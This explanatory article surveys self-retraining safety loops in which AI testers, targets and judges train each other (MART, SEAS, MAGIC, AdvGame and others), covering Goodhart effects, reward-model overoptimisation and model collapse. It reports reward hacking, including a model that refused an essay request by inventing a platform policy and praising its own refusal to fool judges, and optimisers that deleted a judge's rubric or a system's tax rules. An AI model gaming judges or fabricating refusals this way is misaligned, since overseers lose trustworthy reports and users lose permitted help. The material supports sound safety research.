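# Safety training loops in which AI-generated tests retrain both the tester and the model under test

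## The parts of a self-retraining safety loop, and what makes it closed

A self-retraining safety loop is a way to make a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) safer by testing it with other models. One model writes requests meant to draw out harmful answers, the model under test answers them, and an automated judge scores the answers. The developer then trains the model under test on the results, and usually trains the model that writes the requests on them too, before the next round begins.

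Papers in this field use several names for the same parts. The *target*, or defender, is the model whose safety the developers want to improve. The *tester*, or attacker, writes the test cases. Some papers call it a red-team model, because red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The *validator*, also called the judge, evaluator or reward model, decides whether a test case is valid and whether the target's answer was safe. It stands in for the *true standard*, the verdict that the loop's owners would reach with full information and care. A validator can make a mistake by flagging a safe answer or by passing an unsafe one. The second mistake is called a *missed harm*. A *blind spot* is a kind of failure that the validator regularly passes.

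Developers build these loops mainly because human testing is slow and costly. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that it usually takes dozens to hundreds of annotators, who write prompts and answers over many iterations. The conference version (2024) gives two examples. Anthropic gathered 42,000 red-teaming prompts with more than 100 crowdworkers, and Meta's red team for Llama 2-Chat had over 350 people, who produced 14 batches of prompts in several months.

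Fixed test sets also become less useful over time. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a defence trained on a fixed collection of attacks overfits to them and fails against new ones. Similarly, a fixed attacker becomes less effective as the target improves.

### One round of MART

MART (Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming) dates from November 2023. Its models are old, but the procedure is simple, and later designs such as DART and SEAS use it as a point of comparison.

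Ge and colleagues trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model to follow instructions, then used the result as the starting point for both the target and the tester. They also curated about 2,400 adversarial prompts by hand, sorted them by topic and style of attack, and set aside about 700 for evaluation. They first trained the tester on pairs of the remaining prompts, teaching it to respond to one prompt by writing another with the same topic and style.

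Each round then has five steps:

1. The tester receives prompts that succeeded in the previous round and writes new ones like them.
2. The target answers each new prompt.
3. Two reward models score every answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. A reward model is a model trained on human preferences to put a number on an answer.
4. A prompt whose answer falls below a safety threshold counts as a successful attack and joins the tester's training data. An answer that clears both a safety threshold and a helpfulness threshold joins the target's training data.
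5. Both models train on their new data.

Three of the paper's examples show how the filter works. Asked for swear words in English and Spanish, the target listed them, and the answer got a safety score of 0.02. Asked for a tweet that called someone a drug user because he lived in San Francisco, the target refused flatly. That answer scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the filter excluded it from the training data. Asked what a person who wanted to skip taxes might ask an accountant, the target pointed out that this is illegal and offered questions about legal tax savings. That answer scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, so the filter kept it.

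The training in step 5 is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the developer gives a model example inputs with desired outputs and adjusts it to make those outputs more likely. In MART, the target trains on its own best answers and the tester on its own successful prompts, rather than on safety examples written by hand. Everything either model learns about safety in a round therefore comes from examples that passed the reward models' thresholds.

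### Who measured the fall of 84.7%

In MART's main result, violations fell by up to 84.7% after four rounds. Ge and colleagues measured this on SafeEval, a set of 752 prompts split off from the hand-curated collection. SafeEval is a *held-out test*, meaning its prompts were kept out of training, but they came from the same source as the training prompts and share their topics and attack styles.

The safety reward model that had filtered the training data also graded this test. By its scores, the share of unsafe answers fell from 31.4% to 4.8%. Human annotators flagged 17.2% of answers before training and 8.0% after it, which the paper reports as a fall of 53.7%. On a second set of 2,312 prompts from Anthropic, the reward model's rate fell from 26.7% to 6.9% (roughly 74%) and the human rate from 12.1% to 4.9% (roughly 60%). On both sets, the human annotators also found that the target had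 become safer, but by a smaller margin than the reward model did.

On SafeEval, the reward model gave the target a higher violation rate than the annotators did at the start and a lower one at the end. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that the target had learned to exploit the reward model, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 show a similar gap and never went through MART. The reward model put their violation rates at 2.9% and 2.7%, while the annotators put them at 5.7% and 5.6%. The reward model may miss some of the rarer failures of any fairly safe model. It ranked all the models on SafeEval in the same order as the annotators did, so it is more trustworthy for comparing models than for measuring how much a model improved.

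Later papers mostly report an *attack success rate*, the share of test cases on which the target is judged to have failed. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate for N prompts as (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N, where each c is 1 if a classifier marks the attack as successful and 0 if it does not. The rate depends on both the prompts and the classifier, so it means little until the reader knows who supplied each.

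A target could also reach a rate of zero by refusing everything, so developers measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user asking how to kill a Linux process, which only means stopping a running program. In MART, the helpfulness threshold guards against over-refusal, and the target's helpfulness scores fell by only 3% to 4% between the first round and the fourth.

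In MART, the tester's own prompts drew unsafe answers 29.7% of the time in the first round, 31.9% in the second, 20.3% in the third and 10.2% in the fourth. Ge and colleagues also found it hard to collect enough training data for another round once the rate was around 10%. They suggested that further progress would need outside red-teaming, by people or other attack methods.

### Which models the later designs train

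*DART* (Jiang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) keeps MART's layout and adds a check that rejects new attacks too similar to earlier ones. The team first trained its safety reward model on a public set of human-labelled data, but found the scores not credible, blamed noisy labels, and re-annotated part of the data by hand. On Anthropic's prompts, violations then fell from 34.3% to 16% according to human annotators, a relative drop of about 53%, and from 18.9% to 11.6% according to the reward model, a drop of about 39%. A reward model therefore does not always overstate the improvement in the system it trains.

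SEAS retrains both the target and the tester over three rounds, using the safety classifier Llama Guard 2 as its validator. Diao and colleagues also ran testers from different rounds against targets from different rounds. The original tester succeeded against the original target 54.9% of the time but against the final target only 3.1% of the time, while the final tester succeeded against the final target 74.0% of the time. This supports the concern about stale tests, since anyone using only the original tester would have thought the problem was nearly solved. If Llama Guard 2 also judged these attacks, as the set-up suggests, some of the 74.0% could be answers it wrongly flagged, because the tester trains on whatever the classifier flags.

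Two newer designs train by *reinforcement learning*. The model produces its own answers, each answer gets a score called the *reward*, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. This method needs only the scores, not the examples that a model learns to copy in supervised fine-tuning.

In *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), the target and tester take turns training, and one stays fixed while the other trains. The safety classifier Qwen3Guard supplies the reward. The target gains points for a safe answer and loses them for an unsafe or controversial one. A second part of the reward penalises the target for refusing harmless requests and for complying with harmful ones. The tester's reward is the negative of the target's, plus a small term for correct formatting.

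AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues' method, trains the target and the tester at the same time. Its validator, a general-purpose language model given written instructions, picks the better of two answers instead of grading each alone.

AdvGame and MAGIC both tested whether training the tester helps. With an AdvGame tester that did not learn to attack better, the success rate of attacks on the target rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on one public benchmark, WildJailbreak, and from 4.7% to 5.1% on another, HarmBench. In MAGIC, freezing the tester lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 19.8% to 12.7%, but the target's compliance with harmless requests in a test of over-refusal also fell, from 94.5% to 81.2%. A trained tester seems to improve the balance between safety and usefulness, but whether it also lowers the attack success rate depends on the design.

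*A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) describes SISF, a framework that trains no model and instead works while the target model is in use. GPT-4o checks each answer before the user receives it and blocks the harmful ones. GPT-4 Turbo then writes a filter rule from each failure so that the system can block similar prompts before they reach the target. A run through 520 harmful prompts produced about 240 rules.

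| System | Described by | Retrained | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | Ge and colleagues | Target and tester | Two reward models |
| DART | Jiang and colleagues | Target and tester | Two reward models |
| SEAS | Diao and colleagues | Target and tester | Llama Guard 2 |
| MAGIC | Wen and colleagues | Target and tester, in turn | Qwen3Guard |
| AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | Target and tester, together | A general-purpose model as judge |
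| SISF | Slater | No model; the list of rules grows | Target, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo |

All six freeze the validator, as most designs do. A few, including *TriPlay-RL* (2026), retrain it, on the grounds that a fixed evaluator cannot support safety training for long. Others merge the tester and the target, as in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), where a single model plays both roles.

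### Three questions about closure

Engineers call a loop closed when a system's output feeds back into its input, and Slater uses the phrase in that sense. A narrower sense matters more for judging safety claims, in which a loop is closed if no test case, verdict or measurement of progress comes from outside the models in training and their close relatives. Closure in this sense comes in degrees, because the cases, verdicts and measurements can each come from inside, outside or both.

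All six systems start from existing data. MART begins with hand-curated prompts, and each later round builds on the tester's output from the previous round. SEAS relies more on its starting data, because every round draws fresh examples from the original training set, which includes prompts that people rewrote and labelled. The testers in MAGIC and AdvGame rewrite requests from WildJailbreak, and AdvGame also checks that the rewritten request keeps the meaning of the original. SISF's loop is fully open in this respect, because its 520 prompts come from an existing public list.

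An *anchor* is a source of verdicts or cases that the loop's training cannot change, such as human labels or the result of running code. A frozen validator is a weak anchor because, although training cannot change its verdicts, nothing in the loop corrects them when they are wrong.

A frozen judge can still be related to the models being trained, which makes the loop more closed than the word "frozen" suggests. In DART, the safety reward model, the tester and the target all start from the same Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. In SEAS, Llama Guard 2 and the target are both built on Llama 3. Paulus and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model using the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge.

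**Progress.** MART measures progress with both its own reward model, which produced the headline figure, and human annotators, who produced the smaller one. Slater's headline figure for SISF is an attack success rate of 0.27%, which he acknowledges depends mainly on GPT-4o's filtering of answers. He also used GPT-4o to measure that rate. When he tested GPT-4o beforehand, it caught all 200 harmful cases and wrongly flagged 8 of 200 harmless ones, but the harmful answers were simulated. A better measure of what the system learned is that its rules, frozen after the first 260 prompts, blocked 178 of the other 260 (68.5%) without GPT-4o's help.

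Wen and colleagues used Qwen3Guard to compute the reward and to judge most of their safety tests. On one of those tests, WildGuardTest, the attack success rate against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 target fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. They also ran attack programs from other research groups against the same target, with GPT-4o as the judge. Success rates fell from 44.4% to 25.3% for PAIR and from 75.0% to 54.7% for AutoDAN-Turbo. These drops may be smaller partly because the judge changed, but the attacks also adapt to the target, which makes them harder to resist than a fixed list of prompts.

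AdvGame's evaluation is the most open among systems that retrain a target without human graders. GPT-4o, which took no part in the training, did the grading, and the tests included outside attacks. PAIR's success rate against the Qwen target fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. In the same evaluation, the Llama version's compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak requests fell from 98.8% before training to 69.9% after. On XSTest, another over-refusal test, its compliance rose slightly, from 84.4% to 88.0%.

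## How the target learns the validator's errors

In most of these loops, the validator stays frozen while the target trains against it, so the validator's mistakes stay the same while the target's answers shift towards whatever scores well. If the validator fails to recognize some kinds of unsafe answers, those answers also score well, and training makes them more common. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same imbalance in image generators, where a model that keeps updating can overfit to the scoring quirks of a reward model that never changes.

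### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a *Goodhart effect* as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, or measurable stand-in. In a safety loop, the goal is answers that meet the true standard, and the proxy is the validator's score. They describe four kinds of Goodhart effect, which often occur together. The safety-loop examples below are invented.

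A *regressional* effect comes from noise. In the simplest model, the score equals true quality plus a random error, so choosing high scores favors both good answers and answers with large positive errors. Suppose a developer samples 20 answers to each attack and trains the target on the one with the highest safety score. The chosen answers will be safer than average, but less safe than their scores indicate.

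An *extremal* effect occurs when optimisation pushes answers outside the range where the score was reliable. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. A validator trained on short answers might grade them accurately but give slightly higher scores to longer ones. Training would then lengthen the answers until harmful details appeared deep inside long texts that the validator grades inaccurately. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this effect is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the system's behaviour changes sharply, often with little warning.

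A *causal* effect appears when someone changes something that correlated with the goal, without changing the goal itself. In a validator's training data, safe answers about self-harm might often include a helpline number because their writers had recognised the danger. A target that learns to add the number to every answer gets a higher score without making the rest of the answer any safer.

An *adversarial* effect involves another agent with its own objective. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a story, possibly untrue, in which the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. In a safety loop, the tester earns its reward whenever the validator flags an answer. It could learn to write harmless requests whose answers contain alarming words, which would raise the attack success rate without uncovering any harm.

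### A worked example with four kinds of answer

An invented example shows how a blind spot can grow while measured harm falls. Suppose that a target gives four kinds of answer to harmful requests:

- plain refusals, 60% of answers, with a reward of 0
- safe guidance, 10% of answers, with a reward of +1
- open harm, 28% of answers, with a reward of −1
- missed harm, 2% of answers, with a reward of +1 because the validator mistakes it for safe guidance.

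Each round of training multiplies every share by 3 to the power of its reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Before rescaling, a reward of +1 triples a share, a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged, and a reward of −1 cuts it to a third. In the first round this gives 60, 30, 9.3 and 6, which add up to 105.3. Dividing each by 1.053 gives the new percentages.

| Kind of answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
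|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 60% | 57.0% | 35.1% | 15.6% |
| Safe guidance | 10% | 28.5% | 52.6% | 70.1% |
| Open harm (measured harm) | 28% | 8.9% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Missed harm | 2% | 5.7% | 10.5% | 14.0% |
| True harm (open plus missed) | 30% | 14.6% | 12.3% | 14.3% |

The validator now counts almost none of the target's answers as harmful. The true rate of harmful answers also falls by more than half, reaching its lowest point after the second round, but then rises towards 16.7%. At that limit, the target gives only safe guidance and harmful answers that the validator misses, in their original proportion of five to one.

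The validator hasn't changed, but it now catches a much smaller share of harmful answers. At the start it caught 28 of every 30, or 93%. After three rounds it catches about 2%, because nearly all the harm it could recognise has gone. A developer's measurement of the validator's accuracy from before training would no longer apply.

The multiplication rule is a simple version of a standard formula, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × score), where β sets the strength of the optimisation. In the example, β grows by ln 3, or about 1.1, each round. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this formula as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

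The share of harmful responses that the validator misses never grows relative to the share of safe guidance, because both triple. It grows mainly relative to refusals, which earn a lower reward. Changing one reward at a time shows how much that difference in reward matters.

| Change to the rewards | True harm, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 12.3% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
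| Refusals get +1 | 6.8% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Missed harm gets 0 | 11.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Missed harm gets +0.5 | 12.4% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Missed harm gets +1.2 | 15.7% | 17.1% | 24.2% | 100% |

When refusals get the same reward as missed harm, missed harm rises only from 2% to 2.8%, and only because open harm disappears, but refusals end up as 83% of answers. If missed harm gets slightly less reward than safe guidance, it grows for two rounds and then dies out. If it gets slightly more, it overtakes safe guidance in the eighth round and eventually replaces all other answers, while measured harm approaches zero.

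MART's helpfulness threshold would similarly favour a harmful answer that looked both safe and helpful over a flat refusal. MAGIC avoids part of this problem by penalising refusals only when the request was harmless.

### The overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and decline in the quality of real models' answers. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the true standard. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of those comparisons to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

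They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The other method was reinforcement learning. The gold score followed a different formula for each:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the average gold score, with the starting model set at 0. The distance d is how far the model has moved from its starting point, measured as the square root of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL). KL is the logarithm of how many times more likely the optimised model is than the original to give an answer, averaged over the optimised model's answers. An unchanged model has a KL of 0. In the four-answer example, d is about 0.48 after one round, 0.90 after two and 1.19 after three.

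The constant α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β describes how quickly the improvement runs out. Gao and colleagues fitted both to their data separately for each method. According to the formulas, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The small reward model's own score can keep rising after the peak, so the developer cannot tell from the training score when to stop.

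Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still predicted results well at n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable because it gives an infinite slope at the starting point and probably fails there.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the peak was higher and came later. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues also found that an optimised model with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than one with 1.2 billion. Penalising KL had about the same effect as stopping training early.

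A loop can't avoid this problem just by removing the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The reinforcement learning formula fitted those results well, with GPT-4's preferences as the true standard.

These experiments measured general answer quality, and none of them retrained a tester. In MART, human annotators still found the target safer after four rounds than before training. Either its safety had not yet peaked, or any decline after the peak was smaller than the earlier improvement.

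### Larger validators and reasoning validators

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design in 2026 with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its verdicts had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They found that the best achievable improvement grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the limit on KL. Raising K beyond about log M risks overoptimisation.

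If the improvement were simply proportional to √log M, raising M from 600 to 300,000, the range Aouad and colleagues tested, would increase the improvement by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted the data almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. With more labels, the peak would still occur, but at a different point.

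The same pattern appears when the validator grades answers against a rubric (a written list of criteria). *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports an experiment on medical questions in which the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the score used for training kept rising to 72%.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger judges, or judges that reason before giving a verdict, avoid the decline. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the gold judge, scoring answers from 0 to 9. The team trained Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores, some with written reasoning and some without, then used these judges to train three other language models.

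The judges that did not reason had 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. Every model trained against them eventually began *reward hacking*, meaning its training score rose while its gold score fell. Larger judges delayed this and let the gold score peak higher, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, fastest after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers and found that all of them used the same strategy to score well without doing the task. For example, when asked for a 350-word essay on the habits of successful people, a model based on Llama-3.1-8B refused and claimed that platform policy banned essays. It then wrote an end-of-response marker, praised the refusal as correct, and invented a policy that prohibited exactly what the user had asked for.

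The gold judge accepted these answers, and adding a warning about them to its instructions didn't help. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On the benchmark's creative writing questions, the model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Models trained from the other two starting points scored lower there. Training with a judge that compared two answers instead of scoring each one also produced a model that misled GPT-4.1, so AdvGame's use of comparisons would not by itself prevent this kind of failure.

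A judge's agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict these results. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge had an agreement score of 89.34, while a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, but with rubrics written by the gold judge, had a score of 89.72. The gold judge's scores for the model trained against the 14-billion-parameter judge still fell. The reasoning judges had to learn from the gold judge's reasoning to produce high gold scores, so they may also have learned some of its weaknesses.

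Gao and colleagues considered their own models too weak to manipulate their judges, but they thought it plausible that future models could, and warned that the 2022 curves might then break down. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model produced text that misled much larger judges, though the results don't show whether it did so intentionally. The more specific worry for a safety loop is that a validator could count these invented refusals as good safety behaviour.

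### The optimiser that deleted a judge's instructions

The validator in a loop includes the program that turns a judge's words into a number, and this program can also have a blind spot. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a case from a system in which a language model rated the quality of software code from 1 to 5. A second model rewrote the judge's instructions, and the system kept whichever version produced ratings closest to a set of reference scores, without changing any model weights.

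One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. Without the guide, the judge wrote prose that contained no ratings, so the program that read the ratings recorded a default score of 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the empty instructions as the best version so far.

A constant score can have a lower average error than a judge that ranks the code correctly, because average error penalises the judge for being too generous. Suppose experts rate three pieces of code 2, 3 and 4, and a judge rates them 3, 4 and 5. The judge has put them in the right order, but its average error is 1. Rating all three as 3 gives an average error of only 0.67, but doesn't show which is best.

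Wahi's account is unclear about what stopped the empty instructions. According to the text, only a human audit stopped them, but a table of events lists the incident among rejections by automatic checks.

In two other incidents from the same report, an optimiser rewrote the instructions of the system under test, which is closer to what happens to a target. In the first, a data error labelled some contracts as compliant although they lacked required tax clauses. The system correctly flagged the missing clauses, the judge marked this as wrong, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the system's instructions. In the second, the judge gave too much weight to certain keywords. The optimiser added them to every explanation, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system found defects no more precisely than before.

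Wahi concludes that a loop optimizes towards the evaluator's errors instead of averaging them out. The evidence is one author's field report, based on test suites of 9 to 100 cases, mostly in single runs. It shows that these failures can happen, but not how often.

### Agents that adapt to an evaluator's preferences

*Evaluator preference coupling* (EPC) occurs when an agent carries over habits it learned from an evaluator on one kind of task to another kind. Liu (2026) measured it in May and June in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*. This Liu is not the lead author of the study of reasoning judges. *EPC* (2026), from July, turns the method into a standard protocol and claims no new findings.

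The agent has 11 strategies, each a short instruction placed before the task, and each strategy has a weight. One round works as follows:

1. The agent picks a strategy at random, with heavier ones more likely.
2. A model answers the task twice, once with that strategy and once with a fixed instruction to work step by step.
3. The evaluator picks the better answer.
4. If the chosen strategy wins, its weight goes up by 0.08. If it loses, its weight goes down by 0.04. The program then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

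After 30 rounds on visual tasks alone, the agent has a list of weights, w_V. A second run starts with text tasks and then moves to the same visual tasks, ending with the weights w_TV. The *coupling coefficient* is γ = ‖w_TV − w_V‖ / ‖w_V‖, where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A γ of 0 means the earlier training on text did not change the final weights, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong coupling.

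Across eight combinations of evaluator and settings, average γ ranged from 0.00 to 1.18. Four showed strong coupling, and four showed little or none. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, γ averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly 0 in all eight runs in June, although the model's version name was the same. Liu attributes the change to an unannounced update.

A fault in the connection could also explain it. Liu reached GPT-4o through an outside service, and five new runs through a different service on 27 June again gave strong coupling, with an average γ of 1.25. Under the July protocol, a verdict that the program can't read leaves the weights unchanged, so a service that returned unreadable verdicts would also produce exact zeros. Developers who use a commercial model as their validator should still record the version, the service and the date, because the verdicts can change even when the model's name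 doesn't.

The audits are weaker evidence that agents learn an evaluator's errors. The agent picks strategies at random, so two runs can end with different weights by chance, and this also raises γ. The protocol's standard prompt shows the evaluator only the first 300 characters of each answer, and the evaluator may be reacting mostly to format.

Liu also tested whether the preferred strategies were more accurate. When DeepSeek-chat judged its own answers, the strategies' win rates differed from their accuracy by an average of 0.31. But about 93% of the answers were correct, and two equally accurate strategies would each win about half of their comparisons, so a large gap could appear even with a fair evaluator.

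### Whether random errors average out

A validator's mistakes can cancel out over thousands of verdicts if they are random. Suppose that the validator in the four-answer example still misses 2 of every 30 harmful answers, but at random in each round, so that every kind is equally likely to be missed. True harm is again 14.6% after the first round, but it then falls to 5.0% after the second and 1.2% after the third, and tends to zero. Harm keeps falling because training no longer increases one kind of harm by consistently rewarding it.

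Gao and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. Suppose that a validator's score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, that both follow a bell curve, and that both average zero. The expected true quality of an answer with score s is then

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

where Var, the variance, measures how widely a quantity spreads. If the errors spread as widely as true quality does, half of any increase in score is real. The expected quality always rises with the score, so this kind of error can waste effort but can't make answers worse. The declines in Gao and colleagues' experiments must have another cause, and they mostly blame extremal effects.

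Even random errors can be harmful if very large ones are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution, or how likely extreme errors are. It distinguishes a *weak* Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a *strong* one, where it does damage. Damage is more likely when the tail is long, because the highest scores then come mostly from huge errors.

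More data does seem to reduce the effect of random mistakes in the labels used to train a validator. Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed 33.6% of their 300,000 labels, and the improvement still grew with data roughly as it did without the noise. The noise was more likely to change a label when the two answers were close in quality, so many of the wrong labels were also the least harmful.

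The errors that remain in a finished validator often have a consistent direction. In one of Wahi's examples, a judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that hid every error it encountered and contained live passwords. The judge praised the error handling as defensive. More verdicts from the same judge would not correct such a mistake, and a target rewarded by that judge would learn to write code that hides errors. Developers can look for these mistakes by having people check the trained target's highest-scoring answers, where any errors that training has rewarded are most likely to appear.

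## Where repeated training on filtered, generated data leads

A model that trains on text from an earlier model can gradually lose the rarer parts of what the earlier model had learned, even if no validator scores anything. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this *model collapse* in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The model loses information about rare cases in early collapse, and by late collapse its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

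Unlike a Goodhart effect, model collapse doesn't require pressure to raise a score. It requires only repeatedly drawing a limited number of samples from a model and fitting the next model to them, over many rounds. If the samples happen to omit something rare, the next model cannot learn it. Errors also build up when a model is too simple to represent the data or when training fits the model to the data imperfectly.

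The two problems can occur in the same loop. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn that model collapse may follow when developers repeatedly use the same language model evaluator to both train and grade search systems.

### Collapse in a single variable

The simplest example uses a normal distribution, the bell curve described by a mean and a variance. Someone draws n numbers from the curve and fits a new curve to them by *maximum likelihood*, choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable. They then draw n numbers from the new curve and repeat the process.

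The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. These numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance comes out slightly too small. On average, each generation multiplies the variance by (1 − 1/n), which after k generations gives

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^k × starting variance.

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left on average after 100 generations, because 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. Most runs lose more, because a few runs with unusually large variances pull the average up. A typical run has only about 13% left.

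Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that the variance in any single run still tends to zero. For example, if the variance rises or falls by half in each generation with equal probability, the average change is zero, but one rise and one fall leave only 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the original variance. Suresh and colleagues also found that the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to n, so larger samples delay collapse.

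### Rare cases in a store of safety tests

Suppose a team keeps a store of 1,000 test cases. In each round, the tester learns from the store and writes 1,000 new cases, which replace the old ones. Even a tester that learned exactly how common each kind of attack is in the store would sometimes leave out a rare kind by chance. Later testers would then have no examples of it to learn from.

According to Suresh and colleagues, a kind of case that appears λ times in the original store has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k) of surviving k rounds. Their more exact formula gives roughly these probabilities:

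| Cases of this kind at the start | Still present after 4 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 4% |
| 5 | 85% | 58% | 17% |
| 50 | over 99% | over 99% | 85% |

MART ran for only four rounds and SEAS for three, so chance alone would mostly remove kinds of attack that had only a handful of examples. These rare kinds can still be important, because the target may never have learned to resist them. If a missing kind had succeeded more often than the others, its loss would lower the measured attack success rate even if the target had not changed. The loss would not show in the size of the store, which would still hold 1,000 cases.

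### Replacing old data or keeping it

Shumailov and colleagues tested for collapse in OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter language model, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia articles. They split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They then trained the next generation of the model on that output and repeated the process.

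The paper measures *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, performance got worse, which the paper describes as a loss "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". The decline was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

Later generations produced more of the text that was most probable under the first model, but also some that the first model would never have produced. Beam search, the method used to generate the text, may have contributed to the increase in probable text. It looks for the most probable continuation, so it would remove unusual text even without sampling error.

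In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size. In one version, the new stories replaced the previous dataset. In the other, the team added them to all the earlier data, including the original stories.

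They measured test loss, another score that is lower when a model predicts text better. A GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters started at 1.82. When generated data replaced the old data, the loss rose to 2.39 by the fourth generation and 2.91 by the tenth. When the old data was kept, the loss was 1.74 in the fourth generation. Keeping the old data also made the training set larger, so the team tried replacing it with a generated dataset as large as the combined one. The loss still rose to 2.18. With replacement and less varied sampling, it reached 9.85 by the tenth generation, which supports the suspicion that beam search made the earlier results worse.

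Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear regression, where the model estimates a weight for each input. If E is the expected test error of the first model, then after n generations:

- Replacing the data gives an error of E × n.
- Keeping all the data gives an error of E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds about 1.64 × E.

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times its starting value if each generation's data replaces the last, and 1.63 times if all data is kept. When all data is kept, generation i contributes only 1/i of the dataset, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The proof assumes that a linear model fits the true data and that every generation adds the same number of examples.

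A limit on average error doesn't guarantee that rare cases survive. In another of the team's experiments, with models that generated pictures of faces, keeping the old data greatly slowed the decline, but details such as glasses and accessories still disappeared. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "model collapse" to mean that error keeps getting notably worse, while Shumailov and colleagues also include the early loss of rare cases. The reply's results are therefore more reassuring about late collapse than about early collapse.

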